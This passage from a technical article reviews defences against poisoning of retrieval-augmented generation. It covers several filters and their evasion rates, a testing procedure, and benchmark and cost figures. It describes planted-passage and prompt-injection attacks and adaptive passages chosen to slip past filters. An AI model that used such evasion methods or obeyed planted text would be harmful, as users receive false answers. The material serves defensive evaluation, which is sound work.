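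Blocking a false answer does not mean that the user gets the true one. Li and colleagues followed 1,945 cases in which ordinary RAG had given the attacker's answer, and recorded what happened once CoordGuard always removed the component. They then tried filling the empty places with other passages related to the question:

| Answer after filtering | Nothing added | Passages replaced |
|---|---|---|
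| Correct | 21.0% | 40.2% |
| The attacker's | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Another wrong answer | 60.8% | 50.1% |
| No answer | 6.0% | 1.4% |

When the removed passages were not replaced, the model still gave a different wrong answer in most cases where the filter blocked an attack. The filter may have removed genuine evidence along with the planted passages, or the search may have found none to begin with. The small model also knew few of the answers. In these cases, "I don't know" would have been better for users than the wrong answer they usually got.

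Replacing the passages nearly doubled the share of correct answers. It also raised accuracy from 14.5% to 27.9% on clean questions where the filter had removed an honest component. Ordinary RAG scored 21.9% on the same questions.

The replacements came from further down the keyword search results, which contained no planted text because the researchers added the attack only after that search. In a live system, those results could contain planted text too. In a harsher test that returned the removed passages to the candidates, the replacement step readily brought the false claim back. The attack succeeded about 45% of the time against a variant that kept one passage from the component and filled the other places from the ordinary ranking.

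A developer should therefore take replacements from a source the attacker cannot easily edit, such as a fixed copy of an encyclopedia or a set of approved company documents. If no such source exists, it is safer to tell the user that the evidence is unreliable than to keep searching the same collection.

### Filters that trust the largest group

Other filters work the opposite way. They keep the passages that belong together and remove the outliers, on the assumption that most retrieved passages are honest. Whether this is right depends on who wrote the largest group:

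| Five retrieved passages | Remove the tight group | Keep the tight group |
|---|---|---|
| Three planted and similar, two genuine | Correct | Wrong |
| One planted, three genuine and similar, one irrelevant | Wrong | Correct |

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters passages by how each one changes the internal state of a separate small model. The model encodes the question alone and then with each passage, and the difference between the two states is the shift that passage causes. *RAGSentinel* subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of the results, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then measures how far each passage's shift is from this point and from its nearest neighbours, and keeps the closest passages, up to half of the total.

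When one passage in ten was planted, the filter cut the attack success rate with Mistral 7B on Natural Questions from 40% to 4%. With no planted passages, the filter lowered Mistral's accuracy by zero to five points across the three question sets. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by seven points on Natural Questions, 15 on HotpotQA and 14 on MS MARCO.

Quan and colleagues prove that the selected passages contain no planted ones, provided that planted passages make up less than half of the set, genuine shifts lie close together and planted shifts lie far from them. The proof limits how far planted passages can move the median. For k retrieved passages, k′ of them planted, the limit is the spread of the genuine shifts multiplied by

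k / (k − 2k′).

With ten passages, this factor is 1.25 for one planted passage, 2.5 for three and 5 for four. The genuine passages must therefore be far more alike to withstand four planted passages than one. In the experiments, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one when about four in ten passages were planted, so the defence failed before planted passages were in the majority.

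Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three filters for searches that return 50 passages:

- The first sorts the passages into three clusters and keeps the largest.
- The second removes passages whose opening words closely repeat the question, a common trick for ranking high in a search.
- The third asks a language model what it already believes, and removes passages that strongly contradict it. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

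With five planted passages per question on Natural Questions, the first two filters cut attack success from 67% to 3%. Checking the opening words alone cut it to 4%, and clustering alone cut it to 33%. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead of repeating it, attack success with the first two filters rose to 32%. Adding the third filter lowered it to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, presumably because the model could already answer many of the questions.

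Bin Munir and colleagues also tested up to 20 planted passages, and attack success stayed at 4%. They conclude that adding passages cannot defeat the defence as it would a vote. But the planted passages in that test repeated the question, so the check on opening words could remove each one individually, however many there were. The clustering step does depend on which group is largest, and it was unreliable with only five retrieved passages, when attack success was between 85% and 93%.

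*SeCon-RAG* (2025) compares the content of each document with a set of verified clean documents, adds a clustering filter, and then looks for conflicts among the remaining documents. Li and colleagues reran the clustering approach against their own attack, splitting the passages into two clusters and keeping the more consistent one. The attack succeeded 40.7% of the time, compared with 15.3% against CoordGuard on the same questions, because the more consistent cluster was often the planted one. This result is weak evidence about the comparison with verified documents, which could help if those documents cover the question.

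Li and colleagues saw a similar problem with GRADA, which ranks passages using a graph of their similarities. As they weighted relevance to the question more heavily, attack success rose from 24.5% to 35.2%, because attackers write their passages to be relevant.

### Using the model's attention

As a language model writes an answer, it assigns each earlier word a weight, called attention, that affects how much the word influences the next one. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, use these weights to look for a passage with too much influence. They add up the attention that the answer gives to the most important words in each passage, then divide by the total for all the passages:

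share of passage i = a_i / (a_1 + … + a_k).

In clean searches, the shares are usually close to equal. With ten passages, each would get around 10%. If one planted passage determines the answer, it might get 40%, mostly for the words that state the false answer. The filter measures how much the shares vary, removes the passage with the largest share if the variation is above a threshold, and repeats up to a set limit.

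This improved accuracy by up to about 20% over earlier defences. Attacks designed to hide the unusual attention succeeded up to 35% of the time. The 2026 conference version of *Through the Stealth Lens* adds that these attacks need a lot of computation, and that a separate open model can supply the attention weights when the main model is closed, like GPT-4.

The method assumes that fewer than half of the passages are planted. It is suited to catching a single planted passage, which clustering misses. It may be weaker against several, because the attention can spread across them so that none stands out. If a poor search returns only one useful passage, the method could remove that too, because it should receive most of the attention.

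Dekel and colleagues' defence, which stops passages from influencing one another inside the model, has a similar strength. They combined it with RAGDefender and tested both on Natural Questions with Llama 8B. Each cell shows accuracy, then attack success:

| Planted passages | No defence | RAGDefender | Blocked attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 33% / 41% | 28% / 33% | 37% / 17% | 31% / 17% |
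| 2 of 5 | 25% / 52% | 35% / 19% | 23% / 39% | 31% / 16% |
| 3 of 10 | 20% / 55% | 38% / 20% | 20% / 43% | 34% / 14% |

Blocking attention worked best against one planted passage, and RAGDefender was far better against two or three. Combining them gave the lowest or joint-lowest attack success in every row, but in each row one of the two methods alone was more accurate. The combination makes sense for a developer who controls the model and does not know how many passages an attacker will plant.

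### Checking claims in long answers

Removing a whole passage is wasteful when only one sentence in it is false. A page about the bridge might give the wrong year but the right engineer, and a user who wants a short history needs both facts. *MIRAGE* therefore checks individual claims:

1. It extracts claims from the retrieved passages, sentence by sentence.
2. A program that judges how two statements relate links claims that support or contradict each other across documents.
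3. For the highest-ranked claims, it searches for evidence against them. If most of what it finds contradicts a claim, the claim loses weight.
4. It removes claims until the rest are consistent.
5. If the result seems reliable, the language model receives only the remaining claims. If not, the model answers without any retrieved text.

Searching for contrary evidence helps because the first search may have returned only passages that support the attacker's claim. But it works only if someone has published a correction and the search can find it. For the village bridge, there may be no correction. The three planted passages would then support one another, and the false year could pass as a verified claim. Answering without retrieval wouldn't help either, because the model has never learned the year.

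### Checking where passages come from

Li and colleagues suggest adding provenance (where a passage came from) because similarity alone cannot distinguish coordinated passages from ones that honestly agree. A simple check would record each passage's publisher, author, date and cited source, then count passages with the same origin as one.

If A, B and C all cite one blog post, 1913 has one source instead of three. D also gives 1931 one source, so the two dates tie. Checking provenance removes the attacker's advantage in numbers, but the system still needs a reason to prefer one source to the other, for example a county record to an anonymous blog. Unlike CoordGuard, this check would leave three honest pages alone if they had separate origins.

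It assumes that the recorded origins are true, which is hard to ensure on the open web. Counting each site in the Pravda network once would still give the network many votes, and excluding known sites made little difference in GDI's test. An attacker can also invent separate authors and cite different sources in each passage.

A company's own document store is better suited to such checks because it can record which account added each file and when. Three new files from one account that all give the same unusual answer would deserve a review, even if they shared no wording.

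## Testing the defence and counting its cost

The same defence can help one model and hinder another, and its effect on clean accuracy varies between question sets. Developers therefore need to test a defence with the model, documents and questions their live system will use.

### A test procedure

1. Collect several hundred questions from real users, with answers that people have checked. Set half of them aside for choosing settings.
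2. Answer the other half with three systems: the model without retrieval, ordinary RAG, and RAG with the defence. Use the same saved passages for the last two.
3. Split the questions into those the model can answer from memory and those it cannot. Ask each one several times, so that a lucky guess does not count as knowledge.
4. Set any thresholds on clean searches from the half set aside, without looking at attacks.
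5. Choose a false answer for each question, one that the undefended system does not already give. Plant passages that support it, raising the poison count from zero to a majority (three out of five, for example).
6. Repeat with near-identical copies, with differently worded passages, and with passages that give different reasons for the false answer.
7. Have someone who knows the defence write passages to defeat it.
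8. Put the planted passages into the real collection and record how many the retriever returns.
9. Run the test again after any change to the model, retriever, encoder, collection or number of passages.

Step 5 should change the number of poisoned passages while keeping the question and the honest evidence the same. Li and colleagues point out that sorting ordinary searches by poison count mixes the effect of the poison with the effect of scarce honest evidence. The retriever may return three planted passages because few honest pages cover the subject, and such a question would be hard even without an attack.

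Step 7 matters because a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Xiang and colleagues note that many defences in AI security seemed sound until stronger attacks later defeated them. An attacker who knows how Astute RAG works might discredit the correct answer as well as promote a false one.

In their strongest test of CoordGuard, Li and colleagues chose passages that both misled the model and scored low on the filter's measure. This raised attack success from 59% to 74% against ordinary RAG, but only from 17% to 23% when the filter always removed the suspicious component. The filter was easier to evade at its most cautious threshold, set above 95% of clean scores. There, passages chosen for low scores cut the share of attacked questions on which the filter acted from 33% to 13%, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

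Zhou and colleagues also tested TrustRAG on RedditQA, a set of Reddit posts containing factual errors that people made in good faith. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary RAG answered 27.3% of the questions correctly and repeated the error in 43.8% of cases, while TrustRAG answered 72.2% correctly and repeated the error in 11.9%.

Li and colleagues recommend monitoring the filter between tests, tracking how often it acts and how many passages it removes. A sudden rise could mean an attack, or just that new documents resemble one another more than the old ones did.

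### Reading a set of results

The invented results below cover 200 questions, half of which the model can answer from memory. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, the attacker's answers and refusals, in that order. The remaining answers are wrong in some other way.

| Questions | Poison count | Ordinary RAG | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0 | 90 / 0 / 2 | 94 / 0 / 2 |
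| Known | 1 | 60 / 32 / 2 | 90 / 6 / 1 |
| Known | 3 | 30 / 66 / 0 | 80 / 15 / 2 |
| Unknown | 0 | 50 / 2 / 15 | 48 / 2 / 20 |
| Unknown | 1 | 30 / 45 / 5 | 31 / 38 / 14 |
| Unknown | 3 | 10 / 82 / 1 | 10 / 62 / 21 |

The defence cuts attack success with three planted passages from 74% to 38.5%, averaged over all the questions. Most of that gain comes from questions the model could already answer without retrieval. The defended system gets 80% of those right, which is still worse than the model without retrieval, since that model by definition answers all of them correctly.

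On the unknown questions, the defence lowers attack success by 20 points and raises refusals by the same amount, while accuracy stays at 10%. Refusing is better than repeating a planted falsehood, but the user still has no answer. Operators of a service for private documents should expect results like those in the last three rows.

### How scores mislead

Searching an answer for the expected words is quick, but if the expected answer is Everest, it marks "Mount Fuji, not Everest" as correct. A response that names both the correct answer and the attacker's counts towards both accuracy and attack success. On HotpotQA, Li and colleagues found that 22% of ordinary RAG's responses named both. For CAD, a method that makes the model rely more on its passages, accuracy and attack success added up to 105%.

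Astute RAG puts its final answer between markers, so a scoring program can avoid some of these errors by reading only that part. The program should still put answers that name both options in a separate category. A language model can instead judge what an answer means, but a person should check a sample of its decisions.

Attack success also depends on which questions the tester includes. Let e be the share of targeted questions for which the retriever returns at least one planted passage, A the attack success rate on those questions, and b the rate at which the system gives the attacker's answer on the rest. The rate over all targeted questions is then

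eA + (1 − e)b.

Suppose that, for the unknown questions in the table, the real retriever returns no planted passages half the time, one 30% of the time and three 20%. The defended system then gives the attacker's answer to about 48% of the questions for which planted passages are retrieved, but to 25% of all targeted questions. The first figure is better for comparing defences, and the second for estimating the risk to users, because it also counts the questions for which the retriever returns no planted passages.

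Small samples also make results imprecise. With 100 questions, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine points, and with 400 questions the margin is about four and a half. Comparing two systems question by question gives a narrower margin. When Li and colleagues did this for CoordGuard with its threshold set above 80% of clean scores, they estimated that the true effect on clean accuracy was between a loss of 2.8 points and a gain of 0.4.

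### RAG Security Bench

A shared benchmark makes it easier to compare defences. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) introduced RAG Security Bench in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It covers 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question sets, each also available in two expanded versions with more passages that support the correct answers. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a false answer and six to make the system refuse to answer, including three that do so only when a question contains a trigger phrase.

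For each type of attack, the researchers used 100 questions and retrieved five passages per question. GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and judged the answers. The researchers averaged the results of five runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in the answers but does not make up for the small number of questions.

These are some of the results on Natural Questions, with accuracy first and attack success second. The CorruptRAG-AK attack makes each planted passage as persuasive as possible. JamInject and Phantom are meant to make the model refuse to answer.

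| Attack | No defence | RobustRAG | Astute RAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 27% / 62% | 43% / 31% | 39% / 58% | 68% / 5% |
| Prompt injection | 2% / 94% | 39% / 28% | 42% / 42% | 72% / 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 4% / 88% | 46% / 26% | 23% / 69% | 70% / 4% |
| JamInject | 15% / 85% | 42% / 53% | 78% / 8% | 75% / 1% |
| Phantom | 99% / 0% | 84% / 14% | 95% / 0% | 82% / 0% |

RobustRAG resisted all seven false-answer attacks better than Astute RAG but resisted all six refusal attacks less well. A planted instruction to refuse contains no competing fact, so a model that has already recalled the answer can ignore it. Two detectors for unusual passages changed each attack's success rate by at most four points.

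The Phantom row is effectively a test without an attack, because the retriever returned almost none of the planted passages. TrustRAG still lowered accuracy from 99% to 82%. RobustRAG's attack success rate of 14% comes from refusals that the defence itself caused, which the benchmark counts as successful attacks for this type of attack.

The benchmark does not test a range of poison counts directly, but its retrieval scores show what they were. If an attacker plants M passages and the retriever returns K, of which m are planted, the F1 score for retrieving planted passages is

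F1 = 2m / (K + M).

PoisonedRAG had an F1 score of 1.00 on HotpotQA, which is possible only if the attacker planted five passages per question and the retriever returned all five. On that basis, the average poison counts on Natural Questions were:

| Collection | PoisonedRAG, poison count | Attack success | CorruptRAG-AK, poison count | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 62% | 4.8 | 88% |
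| Medium expansion | 2.4 | 11% | 2.0 | 50% |
| Large expansion | 1.0 | 3% | 0.9 | 20% |

The main comparison of defences therefore left the model with almost no unpoisoned passages. This may explain why Astute RAG did badly against PoisonedRAG, since it had little except GPT-4o-mini's memory to compare with the planted text. RobustRAG's 43% accuracy is harder to explain, because it too had few passages to support the correct answer, and it got almost nothing right in Zhou and colleagues' comparable test. GPT-4o-mini may have drawn on its memory when writing the final answer from keywords, or the two teams may have implemented the method differently.

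The expanded collections had a larger effect than most of the defences. They reduced the poison count and gave the model several unpoisoned passages with the correct answer. Changing the model mattered less. Across ten models from 2024 and 2025, PoisonedRAG's success on the original collection ranged from 54% to 76%. A developer should record how many unpoisoned passages support the correct answer, along with the poison count, because a collection with many correct pages will make any defence look effective.

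Zhang and colleagues conclude that current defences do not provide robust protection, although TrustRAG kept attack success to 6% or less against every attack on Natural Questions. Those attacks used five planted passages written in the same way, which is the easiest case for a clustering filter. TrustRAG did much worse in Li and colleagues' retest, where the wording varied. Lee and Kim's 2026 benchmark is narrower, but it fills part of this gap in testing by varying the wording.

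### Calls, tokens and time

Published figures for the same defence's resource use can differ by a factor of three or more. The table shows each figure as a multiple of that for ordinary RAG. The last column comes from Zhou and colleagues, who timed 100 questions from each of three sets with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Calls to the model | Designers' own estimate | Time in Zhou and colleagues' test |
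|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Astute RAG | 2 by default, 3 in the timing test | Under 1.05 | 1.7–2.0 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 11 | 1.16–3.65 | 11.2–12.1 |
| TrustRAG, filter only | 1 | 1.3–1.4 | 1.3–1.4 |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 3 | 2.1–2.3 | 2.1–2.3 |
| CoordGuard | 1 | Under 1.1 | Not tested |

The two estimates for Astute RAG measure different things. Wang and colleagues estimated cost and delay by counting tokens and calls, and did not time the method. The increase of under 5% can refer only to tokens, because the number of calls doubles. Token use rises so little because the first call is short and the model reads the retrieved passages only once.

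A token count also gives equal weight to tokens read and tokens written, although a model reads a prompt quickly and writes one token at a time. Suppose ordinary RAG reads 5,100 tokens and writes 10, while Astute RAG reads 5,180 and writes 180. Astute RAG uses only 4.9% more tokens in total but writes 18 times as many, so it could easily take twice as long. Many providers also charge more for written tokens. Zhou and colleagues' test used a third call, probably because they ran consolidation and the final answer separately, and that call adds to the time.

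The two measurements of RobustRAG's running time probably differ mainly because of whether the calls ran one after another. Zhou and colleagues counted 11 calls, which fits ten passages and a final answer, and measured about 12 times the running time of ordinary RAG. Each call therefore took about as long as an ordinary answer, as it would if the calls ran in sequence. Xiang and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.16 to 3.65 with Mistral 7B and ten passages on a single graphics processor. A processor can handle several short prompts together, and each of RobustRAG's isolated prompts contains only one passage.

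The number of calls is also a poor guide to RobustRAG's price. If ordinary RAG reads k passages of L tokens each, plus an instruction and question of c tokens, it reads kL + c tokens. RobustRAG reads

k(L + c)

tokens and then a short final prompt. With ten passages of 500 tokens and c = 100, that is 5,100 tokens for ordinary RAG and 6,000 for RobustRAG before the final prompt, an increase of about a fifth. A customer who sends the ten calls at once may wait only a little longer than for two ordinary calls, provided the service accepts that many together.

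CoordGuard needs no extra calls. Li and colleagues found that it added a median of about 33 milliseconds per question, and less than 70 for 95% of questions, which was under a tenth of the time the model took to answer. Converting the question and passages into vectors takes nearly all of that time, and the graph calculation takes only about 1.3 milliseconds. A developer can prepare the passage vectors in advance if the collection is fixed, but results from a live web search usually need converting each time.

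*SeCon-RAG* gives another comparison of running times on Natural Questions, with every retrieved passage poisoned. TrustRAG took 0.67 minutes per batch, Astute RAG 0.70 and SeCon-RAG 1.06. The paper's text describes SeCon-RAG as only 10 seconds slower than the other two, but the gap in these figures is more than 20 seconds.

A live system can avoid some of Astute RAG's delay by running the recall step during the search, because recall needs only the question. In testing, a developer can save the recalled passage and reuse it at every poison count. This reduces the number of model calls and ensures that differences between runs do not come from changes in the recalled passage.
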